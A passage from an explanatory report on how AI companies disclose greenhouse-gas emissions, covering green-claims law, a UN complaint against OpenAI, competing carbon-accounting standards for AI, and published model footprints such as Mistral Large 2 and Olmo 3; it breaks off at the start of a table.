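A safe harbour is a rule that protects a company from liability if it meets certain conditions. No EU, British or US federal law offers one to a company just for publishing its emissions before it had to. Existing protections cover particular kinds of statement.

California's SB 253 protects companies from penalties for mistakes in their Scope 3 figures if they had a reasonable basis for them and acted in good faith. This protection covers only penalties under that law, and a court has blocked the Scope 3 requirement. American securities law protects listed companies' forecasts if they come with meaningful warnings, so it could cover an emissions target but not last year's total emissions. That protection doesn't apply to statements made in an initial public offering, when a company such as Anthropic attracts the most attention. California also gives companies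 a defence against some claims of false environmental advertising if they followed the federal guidelines. This defence depends on careful wording, so publishing early doesn't help a company qualify for it.

### Green claims in Europe

Since 27 September 2026, EU countries have had to apply Directive 2024/825, which tightens the rules on environmental advertising to consumers. It bans using offsets, which are payments for emission cuts or carbon storage elsewhere, to claim that a product has a neutral, reduced or positive effect on the climate. Advertising a "carbon-neutral chatbot" is therefore illegal if the provider reached neutrality by paying for forests, even if the forests do absorb the carbon.

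The directive also bans vague claims such as "green AI" unless the company can demonstrate recognised excellent environmental performance. A company may not make a claim about a whole product when it applies to only one part. An advertisement for "AI powered by renewable energy" could break this rule if the data centres used to answer prompts run on renewable power but the model was trained using electricity from gas. A promise such as "net zero by 2035" needs a detailed and realistic public plan, with measurable targets that an independent expert checks regularly.

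Under the directive, an environmental claim is a commercial message that states or implies a benefit, so an emissions figure alone probably doesn't count. Mistral's figure in tonnes of CO2e, for example, doesn't suggest that its model is good for the climate. But the rules do apply to an advertisement saying that each prompt causes half as much CO2e as a year ago, because it claims an improvement. They don't apply to statements that the law requires, so a provider that voluntarily advertises a figure can face a legal challenge that it would avoid by waiting until the figure became compulsory.

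National authorities enforce the rules. When they act together against an infringement that affects several countries, they must be able to impose fines of at least 4 percent of the company's yearly turnover in those countries. A Frankfurt court ruled in August 2025 that Apple could not advertise a watch in Germany as CO2-neutral, in a dispute that began before the new rules applied. Apple had relied on offsets from eucalyptus plantations in Paraguay, and the leases on most of the land were due to run out in 2029. The court thought consumers would expect the carbon to stay stored for much longer. The new directive would make such a claim illegal because it relies on offsets, however long the leases run.

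### Green claims in Britain and the United States

British law allows offset-based claims unless they are misleading. The Competition and Markets Authority, the consumer regulator, expects companies to have evidence for their environmental claims, include important information and consider the product's whole life. A provider that advertised a very low figure per prompt without mentioning emissions from training could fail to meet the last two expectations. Since April 2025 the regulator has been able to fine companies up to 10 percent of their worldwide turnover without first going to court.

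In the US, the Federal Trade Commission can act against deceptive advertising. In its Green Guides, which are not binding, it advises companies to avoid broad claims of environmental benefit, to have reliable scientific evidence for offsets, and to say so if an offset pays for reductions that will not happen for at least two years. The risk from federal regulators may be small under an administration that shows little interest in climate policy, but customers and state officials can sue under state law. California also requires companies that call themselves or their products carbon neutral there to publish how they reached that conclusion and whether an independent party checked it. The maximum penalty is $2,500 a day for each violation, up to $500,000.

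Advertising about what AI can do for the climate is also risky. Beyond Fossil Fuels (2026), a campaign group, says that using AI's climate benefits to justify building data centres is "a new form of greenwashing", since most of the centres will do other work. That is a political accusation, not a legal finding, but a provider would struggle under any of these laws to defend advertising a general-purpose chatbot as a climate solution because researchers had used a different AI system to improve a power grid.

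### Rewriting "carbon-neutral chatbot"

Suppose a provider has measured its emissions and bought enough offsets to cover them. It could replace "Meet our carbon-neutral chatbot" with the following, where the numbers are invented:

> In 2026 an average text response from our chatbot caused about 0.3 grams of CO2e. This covers electricity for the servers and cooling, and a share of the emissions from making the servers. It does not cover your device or the training of the model. Training caused about 12,000 tonnes of CO2e. We used the average emissions of local grids and subtracted no offsets.

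The new version gives a quantity that others can check and does not claim neutrality. It also states what the figure leaves out, and including the training total keeps the small number from misleading readers about the whole model. Using an average matters too, because a median could hide a few responses with very high emissions. The provider would still need records to support each number and should link to the full method.

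The provider can mention its offsets in a separate sentence, such as "We also paid for the restoration of 500 hectares of forest in Brazil." The EU directive doesn't stop companies from advertising their environmental investments, as long as the advertising isn't misleading. The provider should not add that the forest cancels out the chatbot's emissions.

The marketing department will probably prefer the original slogan, and may decide to say nothing if it can't use it. Laws against greenwashing can therefore also discourage useful disclosure. A provider can reduce the legal risk by publishing its figures in a technical report instead of its advertisements, but fewer customers will then see them.

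### The complaint against OpenAI

Companies rarely face penalties under consumer law for not mentioning their emissions, but their silence can lead to other kinds of legal action. On 3 December 2026 ClientEarth, an environmental law group, and the Dutch think tank Leitmotiv complained about OpenAI to the UN Human Rights Council's Special Procedures, independent experts whom the council appoints to examine human rights problems. No court is involved, although *Lawyers challenge OpenAI with complaint to the UN Human Rights Council* (Woollacott, 2026) calls the complaint a legal action.

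The two groups ask the experts to clarify what responsibilities OpenAI has on climate change and what information it must make public. They argue that its emissions contribute to harming people's rights to food, water, health and housing, among others. Focal News reports that they chose OpenAI because ChatGPT started the AI boom and the company has made no public commitments to clean-energy goals.

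Nowak and van Veen base their argument on the UN Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights, which the Human Rights Council endorsed in 2011. The principles are not a treaty and create no legal duties for companies by themselves, so Nowak and van Veen overstate their force by describing them as standards that bind companies. The principles still fit this case well. Under them, companies should address harm linked to their business partners, so OpenAI could not set aside emissions from data centres that it rents. Companies whose work carries a risk of severe harm should also report formally on how they deal with it, though the principles don't mention emissions figures.

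The groups also cite the International Court of Justice's 2025 advisory opinion on climate change and human rights. The opinion deals with the duties of states, so it could more directly support a case against a government that fails to regulate AI companies than one against OpenAI.

### How large the estimate is

The modelling section of the complaint explains how Leitmotiv reached its estimate of an additional 115.78 million tonnes of CO2e from 2026 to 2030. Some press reports give 127 million tons instead. The two figures are probably the same estimate in different units, since 115.78 million metric tonnes equal about 127.6 million American short tons.

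The estimate works out to roughly 23 million tonnes a year. If all of that came from electricity at the American grid's average of 369 grams per kilowatt-hour, OpenAI's data centres would use about 63 terawatt-hours a year, a constant draw of 7.2 gigawatts. At 80 percent use, they would need an average capacity of about 9 gigawatts over the five years. OpenAI and its partners have announced plans for considerably more, so the estimate is plausible if they build a large part of what they have announced. It would be too high if construction fell far behind or much of the power were clean.

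The result also depends on what "additional" means. If OpenAI rents an existing data centre that another company would otherwise have used, OpenAI's own footprint grows, but global emissions may hardly change. The precision of 115.78 million tonnes is also misleading, because nobody can forecast five years of AI construction to the nearest 10,000 tonnes.

OpenAI's spokesperson told reporters that the company was "working with partners that prioritize clean energy" and wanted to use its purchasing power to help utilities add more of it. The company also acknowledged a responsibility to reduce its climate impact. The reply that Focal News quotes contains no emissions figure, so readers have only Leitmotiv's number.

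### What the UN experts can do

The experts don't have to take up the complaint, but if they find it convincing, they can send OpenAI an allegation letter to ask how its emissions relate to its human rights responsibilities. They normally publish such letters and any replies after 60 days. OpenAI doesn't have to reply, and the experts can't fine it, demand its electricity records or order it to cut emissions.

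A letter could still matter in later lawsuits. ClientEarth describes the experts' support as a new tool for courtrooms around the world. Natascha Hospedales, an adviser at the group, told Focal News that a letter from independent international experts "bears a lot of weight". A judge could cite it as an opinion on what a responsible company should do, but would not have to follow it. In 2023 UN experts wrote to the oil company Saudi Aramco after an earlier ClientEarth complaint, but they could not force it to change its plans.

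If OpenAI had published its emissions, it would have answered part of the request for information and given readers an alternative to Leitmotiv's estimate. That would not have protected it completely, because the groups also object to the emissions themselves, and an official total could have given them stronger evidence. A provider with high and rising emissions may therefore decide it is safer not to publish, at least until a regulator or court can compel it to.

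### The UN's request to all AI companies

Six months earlier, the UN had asked for disclosure more directly when Secretary-General António Guterres launched the AI Environmental Transparency Initiative at a climate conference in London on 23 June 2026. UN University reports that the initiative calls on major AI companies to publish the full environmental impacts of their systems, including carbon, water and land. It also asks them to commit to running all their data centres on renewable energy by 2030. "It is time to come clean," Guterres said (St. John, 2026). He repeated the request in July.

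The initiative is voluntary, according to E&E News' *UN chief urges AI industry to quit fossil fuels*, and no company was known to have joined by early December 2026. By contrast, UNEP, the UN's environment programme, counted 37 companies among the more than 90 founding members of the Coalition for Sustainable AI, which France launched with UN agencies in February 2025. A company risks little by supporting sustainable AI in general, whereas Guterres asked for figures that critics could use and a promise with a deadline.

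The energy promise may put companies off more than disclosure does. According to St. John, renewables supply about 27 percent of the electricity that data centres use worldwide, while coal supplies 30 percent and gas 26. Google and Amazon also plan to use nuclear power, which has low emissions but isn't renewable. A company could therefore be willing to publish its footprint and still refuse to join. The UN might have attracted more members if it had let companies sign up to disclosure alone.

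Guterres's term ends on 31 December, so his successor will have to decide how strongly to promote the initiative. UN University lists comparable figures among the initiative's aims, but its announcement doesn't specify a method for calculating them, so two companies could both do what Guterres asked and still publish carbon figures that readers can't compare.

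## Choosing a standard for the figures

A provider that decides to publish its emissions has to choose what to measure. It can use the Greenhouse Gas Protocol's company standards to calculate one year's total for its whole business, or lifecycle standards to calculate the footprint of one product. Several newer documents adapt the lifecycle standards to software and AI. All of these standards and documents leave some choices to the provider, so two providers can follow the same standard and still publish figures that readers can't compare.

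### Standards for a company's total

The World Resources Institute, a research organisation, and the World Business Council for Sustainable Development run the Greenhouse Gas Protocol. Its Corporate Standard, last revised in 2004, explains how a company decides which operations are its own and sorts their emissions by scope. A company that follows it must report Scopes 1 and 2 and may add Scope 3. The Scope 3 Standard of 2011 divides Scope 3 into fifteen categories, and a company that adopts it must report all of them or justify any omissions. For an AI provider, the most important categories are usually purchased goods and services, such as cloud computing, and capital goods, such as servers.

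Both standards count emissions by year. If training a model in 2026 emits 5,000 tonnes of CO2e, all 5,000 tonnes belong in the 2026 inventory, even if people use the model until 2028. Emissions from making servers also belong to the year the provider buys them, even if it keeps them for four years. An inventory can therefore jump during a construction boom, as Meta's emissions from capital goods did in 2025, and fall afterwards while AI use continues to grow.

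Neither standard explains how to divide the 5,000 tonnes among the prompts that the model later answers. In *Amortizing AI Training Carbon Footprint*, the Amazon researchers Bashir, Grimaldi and colleagues (2026) note that a provider needs a product standard to do this.

The Greenhouse Gas Protocol is revising its company standards, including the Scope 2 rules on electricity, but the existing versions still apply.

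### Standards for a product

The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) publishes the main standards for lifecycle assessment. ISO 14040 sets out the principles and ISO 14044 the detailed requirements. Both date from 2006, with later amendments, and cover many kinds of environmental impact. ISO 14067, from 2018, applies the same approach to climate change alone and produces a single figure in CO2e. The Greenhouse Gas Protocol's Product Standard, from 2011, is similar. In September 2025, ISO and the Greenhouse Gas Protocol announced that they would align their standards and write a joint one for product footprints.

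These standards apply to any good or service, so the person doing the calculation must choose the system boundary, the functional unit and the allocation method, all of which strongly affect the result.

For a chatbot, the system boundary (what the calculation includes) could cover failed experiments, idle servers and users' phones. ISO 14044 requires a provider to include every process that contributes significantly, and Bashir and colleagues give 1 percent of energy or mass as the typical threshold for leaving something out. By that test, experiments belong in the footprint. The final training run caused only 37 percent of the emissions of the project that built BLOOM, an open language model, and 4 percent for Moshi, a speech model that a new laboratory built from scratch.

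The functional unit is the amount of output a footprint is calculated for, such as one 400-token response. ISO 14044 requires comparisons between products to use units that represent the same function at the same quality. Suppose a small model causes 0.1 grams of CO2e per response and a large one 0.2 grams. If users need three attempts to get a correct answer from the small model and only one from the large model, the small model causes 0.3 grams per correct answer and the large one 0.2 grams. Quality is difficult to measure because a model can be good at translation and poor at mathematics.

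The allocation method matters whenever several products share emissions. Suppose training a model caused 2,000 tonnes of emissions and the provider uses the model in a chatbot and a coding tool. The chatbot produces 80 percent of the tokens but brings in half the revenue. Its share is 1,600 tonnes if the provider allocates the emissions by tokens and 1,000 tonnes if it allocates them by revenue. Under ISO 14044, the provider should avoid allocation where it can separate the processes, and otherwise should favor a physical measure such as tokens over an economic one.

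A provider that publicly claims its product is better than a competitor's faces stricter requirements under ISO 14044, including a review by an outside panel. The Greenhouse Gas Protocol's Product Standard doesn't support such claims without additional rules for the type of product.

### The formula for software

Software Carbon Intensity (SCI) is a score for the emissions software causes per unit of work. The Green Software Foundation, an industry group whose steering members include Google and Microsoft, created it mainly to help developers cut those emissions. ISO and its partner for electrical standards, the IEC, adopted version 1.0 in March 2024 as ISO/IEC 21031, which is still current. The foundation has since released version 1.1, according to Ecosyste.ms' *Recent Releases of sci*.

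The formula in the Green Software Foundation's *Software Carbon Intensity (SCI) Specification* is:

> SCI = (E × I + M) / R

E is the energy used, in kilowatt-hours, and I is the grid's emissions per kilowatt-hour. M is the software's share of the hardware's embodied emissions. R is the number of functional units, such as responses.

Suppose a server answers 10,000 prompts in an hour and uses 10 kilowatt-hours, including cooling, on a grid that emits 300 grams per kilowatt-hour. The electricity accounts for 3,000 grams of emissions. Making the server produced another 3,500 kilograms, its embodied emissions. The provider expects to use the server for four years, or 35,040 hours, so one hour's share is about 100 grams. The score is (3,000 + 100) / 10,000, or 0.31 grams per response. If another program had reserved half the server, the chatbot's share of the embodied emissions would be about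 50 grams.

On a grid that emits 30 grams per kilowatt-hour, the score falls to 0.04 grams, and the hardware's share rises from 3 percent to 25 percent. Leaving out embodied emissions therefore matters most for providers with the cleanest electricity.

The energy figure must cover all the hardware that the provider reserves, even when it is idle. If the same server answers only 2,000 prompts in an hour at night and still uses 6 kilowatt-hours, the score for that hour is 0.95 grams per prompt. A provider that tested its model only at busy times would publish a figure much lower than its average emissions per prompt.

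Clean-power contracts, renewable certificates and offsets can't lower an SCI score. The provider may use the grid's average emissions or its marginal emissions, which come from the power plants that respond to extra demand. The two can differ a lot. The provider also chooses the functional unit and the boundary, which must include everything that contributes significantly to running the software and may include training. It has to disclose the boundary and method along with the score.

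SCI works best for comparing software with an earlier version of itself. The specification requires a developer making that comparison to calculate both scores the same way, but it has no such safeguard for a customer comparing scores from two companies.

### The AI version of SCI

According to the Green Software Foundation's *How do you measure AI's carbon footprint?*, the foundation ratified SCI for AI, a version of its Software Carbon Intensity standard, in December 2025 after workshops with more than 20 organisations. The standard has a provider score, which covers planning, data preparation, training, testing and retirement, and a consumer score, which covers inference and the systems that support it.

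The Green Software Foundation's *Software Carbon Intensity for AI and EU AI Act Environmental Compliance* (2026) lists the functional units. The consumer score is per token for a language model, per image for an image generator and per completed workflow for an AI agent. For the provider score, the developer chooses emissions per calculation, per training token or per parameter (one of the adjustable numbers inside a model).

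Ratios like these can hide the size of a training run. A developer that causes 1,000 tonnes of emissions by training a model on 10 trillion tokens scores 0.1 milligrams per training token, and so does one that causes 2,000 tonnes by training on 20 trillion. A reader also can't add the provider score to the consumer score, because the first is per token used in training and the second is per token produced for a user. To find a model's lifecycle emissions, the reader would need the totals behind both scores.

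The Green Software Foundation's *SCI for AI Assembly Report* (2025) sets a good test for the standard, which is that two independent teams should reach comparable figures for the same system without talking to each other. The functional units make that hard. In one example, a program makes three calls to a language model to plan, research and write a report, and the foundation counts the whole process as one request. Another team could reasonably treat the program as a language model and count tokens. The foundation acknowledges that companies report their own scores and that the standard doesn't require independent verification.

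Few companies are known to have used the standard. Amadeus, AVEVA, Schneider Electric and Siemens were the first to join a training programme that ran from June to September 2026, and none of them is a leading developer of general-purpose models. The Green Software Foundation's *SCI for AI Bootcamp* describes a company that knew how much data passed through its system but not how much power the hardware used, because another company owned the hardware. The foundation had planned to submit the specification to ISO by mid-2026, but that summer it still expected to do so later in the year.

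### The French specification that Mistral followed

In June 2024, the French standards body AFNOR published AFNOR SPEC 2314, a guide to "frugal" AI that includes a method for assessing AI. Frugal here means reducing the need for energy and materials, if necessary by asking whether a task needs AI at all. France's environment ministry started the project, and more than a hundred people contributed. The *Référentiel général pour l'IA frugale*, as the guide is titled, says that it should not be presented as a French standard, because only the working group approved it.

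The functional unit for an AI system is one year of availability for a stated number of requests. AFNOR calculates the impact as:

> ax + b + cy

Here a is the impact of one inference and x is the number of requests in the year. The fixed impacts, including training, are b. Each retraining adds c, and y is the number of retrainings in the year. If a system handles a billion requests at 0.3 grams of CO2e each, inference causes 300 tonnes. With 500 tonnes for the original training and two retrainings of 50 tonnes each, the total is 900 tonnes. The formula has no term for the number of years the model stays in use, so a provider should state whether b is the full impact of training or one year's share.

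AFNOR sets a wide boundary that includes users' devices, networks, data centres, data preparation and every training run, including failed ones. For electricity, it prefers the emissions of the local grid to figures based on a supplier's contracts. It gives high priority to climate change and the use of metals and minerals, and medium priority to water. If a system contains a model that other systems also use, the provider divides that model's footprint by the estimated number of inferences over the model's lifetime.

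AFNOR also warns that an assessment can only compare two systems and can't give an absolute result. Mistral nevertheless published its results in tonnes. Tonnes are more useful to readers than a ratio, but readers should treat the figures as estimates.

### International standards for AI

On 6 February 2026, the International Telecommunication Union (ITU), the UN's agency for digital technology, approved a voluntary method for assessing AI systems. *Guidelines for assessing the environmental impact of artificial intelligence systems* (2026), known as L.1801, adapts the ITU's general lifecycle method for digital technology to AI. ETSI, a European standards organisation, had a matching text in final draft in April.

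An unofficial guide, *AI finally has an environmental report card*, describes the main rules. A provider reports training and inference separately and covers the hardware from mining to disposal. It divides the impact of training a general-purpose model among the inferences expected over the model's life, and also accounts for how many other models developers build from it. Climate change is the only impact the provider has to report. It may leave out other required elements if it declares partial compliance. Comparisons between two systems need the same functional unit, boundary and time period.

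The guide also says that L.1801 uses location-based figures for electricity only when market-based ones are unavailable. If so, L.1801 conflicts with SCI and AFNOR on one of the most important choices. A provider with clean-power contracts covering all its electricity could report almost no emissions from that electricity under L.1801, but would have to use the grid's emissions for an SCI score.

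ISO and the IEC have no equivalent method for AI yet. Their technical report *Environmental sustainability aspects of AI systems* (2025) gives an overview of the impacts and possible measures, so a provider can't claim that following it makes a footprint comparable. In Europe, the draft standard prEN 18287 should go further, since StandICT.eu's *AI Requirements and guidance for the environmental impact evaluation* lists a harmonised calculation method among the draft's contents. The EU's AI Act requires the European Commission to request standards on AI's energy and resource use, but providers can't be sure that the Commission will adopt any existing method.

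The number of overlapping projects is itself a problem. The ITU's *Towards a coordinated global approach to AI environmental sustainability standardization* (2026) mentions a shortage of experts who understand both AI and environmental sustainability.

### The AI Energy Score

The AI Energy Score compares how much energy models use for the same task. Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, launched it in February 2025 with Salesforce, Carnegie Mellon University and the AI developer Cohere. Hugging Face's *Announcing AI Energy Score Ratings* listed 166 models and 10 tasks, including generating text, generating images and summarising. A later version added reasoning, according to Plushcap's *AI Energy Score v2*.

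Hugging Face runs every test on the same type of GPU, Nvidia's H100, and measures only the energy the GPU uses during inference. The most efficient models for each task get five stars and the least efficient get one. Because the ratings depend on the other models tested, a model could lose a star when more efficient ones are added, even if its own energy use hasn't changed.

Using identical hardware makes the comparison much fairer than one between figures that companies measured in their own data centres, but it also makes the result less realistic. The score omits memory, storage, networking and non-GPU processors, which the Green Software Foundation says can add 30 percent or more. It also omits cooling, training and hardware manufacturing. A provider may use newer chips or chips of its own design, as Google does for Gemini. Results from other hardware aren't comparable with the official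 ones, according to the copy of the project's instructions on Ecosyste.ms.

Hugging Face can test any open model without the developer's help, and its first list included models from Meta, Microsoft, Google and Mistral. The developer of a closed model has to run the test itself, using software that Hugging Face supplies. That keeps the model private, but it also lets the developer decline to take part.

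Salesforce was the first company to agree to disclose scores for its own closed models, according to Smart Energy Decisions' *Salesforce Joins Partners to Launch AI Energy Score* (2025), and Plushcap reports that Salesforce has since made the score part of its processes. The natural place for a rating is a model card, the document in which a developer describes a model's uses and limits. A customer choosing a model for summarising could then see its energy rating next to its accuracy. The customer couldn't use the rating in an emissions inventory, because a star rating can't be converted into tonnes of emissions.

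### Two compliant reports on the same model

Suppose a provider wants to publish the footprint of one 400-token response under ISO 14067. Generating the response causes 0.05 grams of CO2e emissions, including a share of the hardware's emissions. The final training run caused 1,000 tonnes, and the experiments before it caused 3,000. The provider will also use the results of those experiments in two later models.

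One analyst assigns all the experiments to the current model, because the provider ran them to build it. The analyst also expects a competitor to make the model obsolete after a year and 10 billion responses. A second analyst divides the experiments equally among the three models and expects two years of fast growth, with 40 billion responses.

| | First report | Second report |
|---|---|---|
| Final training run | 1,000 tonnes | 1,000 tonnes |
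| Share of the experiments | 3,000 tonnes | 1,000 tonnes |
| Expected lifetime responses | 10 billion | 40 billion |
| Training, per response | 0.40 grams | 0.05 grams |
| Answering, per response | 0.05 grams | 0.05 grams |
| **Total per response** | **0.45 grams** | **0.10 grams** |

The first figure is 4.5 times the second, although both analysts used the same measurements and included the same stages. Both reports can comply if the analysts explain their assumptions. The provider's marketing department would probably prefer the lower figure. An SCI for AI consumer score would be lower still, at 0.05 grams per response, because it leaves out training.

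Real models show similar gaps. Bashir and colleagues calculate that training BLOOM caused 24.7 tonnes of emissions, counting only the power the GPUs used while working on the final run. Including idle servers and shared equipment raises the figure to 39.3 tonnes, and including the manufacture of the hardware raises it to 50.5. With the rest of the development project, the total is 123.8 tonnes, five times the first figure.

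One estimate is that two defensible reports on the same model could differ more than a hundredfold in the training emissions they assign to each request. The estimate multiplies a factor of 5 for the boundary, 6 to 25 for the functional unit and 2 for the model's lifetime, which gives a range of 60 to 250. The functional-unit factor comes largely from comparing easy requests with hard ones. Two reports that both averaged over all requests would be much closer, so a difference of about tenfold is a more realistic warning for readers.

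### What rules for AI would have to settle

General standards allow this much freedom because lifecycle studies have different purposes. An engineer looking for ways to save energy can ignore a training run that is already finished, but a customer comparing two models has to count it. The standards therefore let analysts make their own choices but require them to explain those choices.

Many industries that make physical products narrow the choices with product category rules, which set the same boundary and functional unit for every maker of a product such as floor tiles. AI training has no such rules. In December 2025, a group led by the Open Compute Project, an industry body, and the German research institute Fraunhofer IZM began work on rules for data-centre equipment. Those rules could make the embodied emissions of servers more comparable, but they wouldn't settle how to count experiments.

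Rules for AI models would have to specify which experiments count and how developers divide the emissions from them among several models. They would also have to define when training ends, since developers keep updating models after release. If an update counts as a new model, it starts with its own training footprint and no past use to spread it over. If it counts as part of the old model, the footprint per response changes with each update.

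Training emissions are harder to allocate when a model is open. If every company that builds on Llama 3 includes all the emissions from training it, thousands of reports will contain the same tonnes, but if none does, those emissions will be missing from every product's footprint. Dividing them in proportion to use would be fair, but Meta can't see how often other companies run the model. The original developer could instead publish a fixed amount that others add for each download.

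The rules would also need a way to correct bad forecasts. In the second report above, the provider assigns 0.05 grams of training emissions to each response. If it retires the model after only 10 billion responses, it will have reported only 500 of the 2,000 tonnes. Bashir and colleagues want the provider to divide the missing 1,500 tonnes among the same responses, which would raise the final training figure to 0.20 grams each. This would stop providers from gaining permanently from overly optimistic forecasts, but few customers are likely to notice a correction to a model they no longer use.

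Bashir and colleagues think it is too early for complete rules. They suggest that providers start with the final training run and calculate its emissions from all the power it used, public estimates for the hardware and the local grid's yearly average emissions. This would leave out the experiments, which are too large to exclude under their reading of ISO 14044, so providers would have to state roughly how large the omission is. They conclude that consistent measurement with stated limits is better than waiting, an approach their employer, Amazon, could adopt now.

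The table compares the main standards as they stood in early December 2026.

| Standard | What it measures | Required boundary | Treatment of training | Comparison between products |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GHG Protocol Corporate and Scope 3 Standards | A company's emissions in one year | Scopes 1 and 2, plus all relevant Scope 3 categories under the Scope 3 Standard | Counted in the year it happens, with no separate figure | No |
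| GHG Protocol Product Standard | One product's emissions | Whole life of a finished product | Included; the provider chooses the allocation | Only with additional product rules |
| ISO 14040 and 14044 | One product's environmental impacts | All significant processes, depending on the study's goal | Included if significant; the provider chooses the allocation | Yes, for the same function and quality, with a panel review of public claims |
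| ISO 14067 | One product's emissions | As for ISO 14044 | As for ISO 14044 | Only if both studies use equivalent methods |
| SCI (ISO/IEC 21031) | Software emissions per unit of work | Everything that contributes significantly; the provider draws the line | May be included | Designed for versions of the same software |
| SCI for AI | An AI system's emissions per unit of work | Separate boundaries for provider and consumer | In the provider score only | Intended, but nobody has to verify the scores |
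| AFNOR SPEC 2314 | An AI system's or service's impacts over one year | Devices, networks and data centres | Every run, including failed ones | Yes, between systems assessed in the same way |
| ITU-T L.1801 | An AI system's impacts | Hardware, development, use and disposal | Reported separately and divided among lifetime inferences | Yes, with the same unit, boundary and time period |
| AI Energy Score | A model's energy use on a set task | GPU energy during inference | Excluded | Yes, on the same task and chip |

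## Calculating the footprint of a whole model

Mistral's July 2025 assessment of Mistral Large 2 is the most complete footprint that a commercial AI developer is known to have published. Its total of 20,400 tonnes of CO2e depends on choices that Mistral did not explain. The most important choice is which training runs to count, because experiments and failed runs can emit several times as much as the run that produces the final model.

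### What Mistral measured

The French consultancy Carbone 4 did the calculations with ADEME's support, following AFNOR's method, and two other firms reviewed them. By January 2025 the model had caused 20,400 tonnes of emissions, consumed 281,000 cubic metres of water, and depleted metals and minerals by the equivalent of 660 kilograms of antimony.

Antimony is a scarce metal that lifecycle analysts use as a common unit for materials, much as they use carbon dioxide for greenhouse gases. They weight each material by how fast the world extracts it and how much is left in reserve. In Mistral AI's examples, a kilogram of gold counts as 2.35 kilograms of antimony and a kilogram of copper as 0.000000161 kilograms. The 660 kilograms of antimony equivalent could therefore represent about 280 kilograms of gold or a mixture of many materials.

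An infographic from Mistral AI divides the three impacts by stage.

| Stage | Emissions | Water | Metals and minerals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Storing training data, and developers' laptops | Under 1% | Under 1% | Under 1% |
| Constructing data centres | Under 1% | Under 1% | 1.5% |
| Making, transporting and disposing of servers | 11% | 5% | 61% |
| Power and water for training and inference | 85.5% | 91% | 29% |
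| Network traffic | Under 1% | Under 1% | Under 1% |
| Users' devices | 3% | 2% | 7% |

Applying these shares to the total gives about 17,400 tonnes of emissions from running the servers, 2,200 from making them and 600 from users' devices. In the last column, by contrast, most of the depletion comes from the hardware. If Mistral moved all its computing to a cleaner grid, its emissions would fall sharply, but it would need just as many chips.

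### How much of the total came from training

Mistral's release gives only a combined share for training and inference, 85.5 percent, but The Decoder's *Mistral AI publishes the first comprehensive life cycle assessment* attributed it to training alone. Arcep (2026), the French telecoms regulator, attributed all 20,400 tonnes to training. That is hard to reconcile with the infographic, which includes users' devices and the network traffic that carries responses.

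Mistral's wording is confusing. The release introduces the totals as the footprint of training the model, then says they apply "after 18 months of usage". Mistral released Large 2 in July 2024, so by January 2025 people had been using it for only six months. The 18 months may include development time.

A more precise figure is available only second-hand. Hugging Face's *What kind of environmental impacts are AI companies disclosing?* (2025) cites a paywalled article in which Mistral said that training caused 95 percent of the model's lifecycle emissions.

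Mistral's other numbers make that plausible. A 400-token response from its assistant, Le Chat, emits 1.14 grams of CO2e and depletes resources by 0.16 milligrams of antimony equivalent. If responses had caused all 660 kilograms of depletion, there would have been about 4.1 billion of them, and they would have emitted 4,700 tonnes, or 23 percent of the total. Training also needed hardware, so the true share must be lower than that. (The calculation assumes that all uses of the model cause emissions and depletion in the same proportions as Le Chat.)

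If training did cause 95 percent, the remaining 1,020 tonnes would correspond to at most about 900 million responses of that length. Mistral did not publish the actual number.

### What the release leaves out

Mistral gives no figure for energy, so readers can't separate how efficient its computing is from how clean its electricity is. At the American grid's average carbon intensity, the servers would have used about 47 gigawatt-hours to emit the 17,400 tonnes attributed to running them. On the French grid, which emitted 21.7 grams per kilowatt-hour in 2024, they would have used about 800 gigawatt-hours. The lower figure is closer to what a young company could have used, and Mistral mentions that generative AI often runs in regions with carbon-intensive electricity, but it doesn't say where it trained Large 2.

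The release also omits the number and type of chips, how long Mistral expects to use them and which training runs it counted. Arcep notes that Mistral published a statement on its website but no detailed report, so nobody outside the project can check the main assumptions. Mistral calls the study a first approximation.

Mistral promised to update its environmental reports, but no assessment of a later model was known as of early December 2026. It launched Large 4 in October. According to Mistral AI's *Introducing Mistral Large 4*, the company trained the model on 3,800 Nvidia GPUs in its own European data centres. Using its own data centres should make a new assessment easier, because Mistral can now read the electricity meters itself.

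Readers can't estimate Large 4's footprint by scaling Large 2's in proportion to model size. Large 2 has 123 billion parameters. Large 4 has a trillion but uses only 49 billion at a time, so it is about eight times as large as Large 2 by total parameters but less than half as large by parameters in use.

### Which training runs to count

Lifecycle accounting for language models began with a 2022 study by Sasha Luccioni, Sylvain Viguier and Anne-Laure Ligozat of BLOOM, a model that an international research project had trained on the French supercomputer Jean Zay. They attributed about 73 of the project's roughly 124 tonnes of emissions to runs other than the final one, and only about 11 to manufacturing the hardware. Arcep describes the 124 tonnes as the result of adding manufacturing to 30 tonnes from electricity, which would put manufacturing emissions at about eight times the researchers'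 figure.

*Holistically Evaluating the Environmental Impact of Creating Language Models* (2025) extended the BLOOM approach to a series of open models from the Allen Institute for AI, an American non-profit. Creating the models emitted 493 tonnes, and development used about as much computing as the final training runs.

The most detailed account so far covers the institute's next generation, Olmo 3, a family of models with 7 billion and 32 billion parameters. Morrison, Smith and Strubell (2026), in *The Hidden Cost of Thinking*, put the total at 4,251 tonnes:

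| Activity | Emissions |
|---|---|
| Final training runs | 647 tonnes |
| Experiments, failed runs and other development | 2,757 tonnes |
| Generating artificial training data | 675 tonnes |
| Making the hardware | 172 tonnes |

A footprint limited to the final runs would have included 15 percent of the total. Excluding data generation, development took 82.2 percent of the GPU time because modern training has many stages and the developers had to experiment at each one. Development's share of GPU time was 68.5 percent in pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns from a large body of text, and 97.5 percent in the next stage, where the team tried many mixtures of data.

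The Olmo 3 total is more than eight times that of the earlier models, but part of the increase comes from a change of method. The earlier study multiplied the GPUs' electricity use by the data centre's PUE. The new study also multiplied by 1.74 to cover processors, memory and other equipment. Without that factor, the new total would be about 2,500 tonnes, or five times the old one.

Commercial developers may experiment just as much. Morrison and colleagues cite an estimate, based on financial disclosures, that final training runs account for 10 to 23 percent of what three major AI companies spend on computing for research and development. Olmo's 17.8 percent is within that range, but the comparison is loose because a company's spending also includes research for products it never releases.

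Mistral's figure of 20,400 tonnes should cover failed runs, because AFNOR's method includes them, but Mistral did not confirm this in its release. If it counted only the final run and experimented as much as the Olmo team, the full footprint would exceed 100,000 tonnes.

### Models that share a base

Developers often train one base model and then adapt it into several products, so they have to decide how to divide the base model's emissions among them. Training the larger Olmo 3 base model emitted about 503 tonnes. Turning it into a reasoning model added 33 tonnes, while turning it into an ordinary instruction-following model added 2 tonnes.

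| Treatment of the base | Reasoning model | Instruction model |
|---|---|---|
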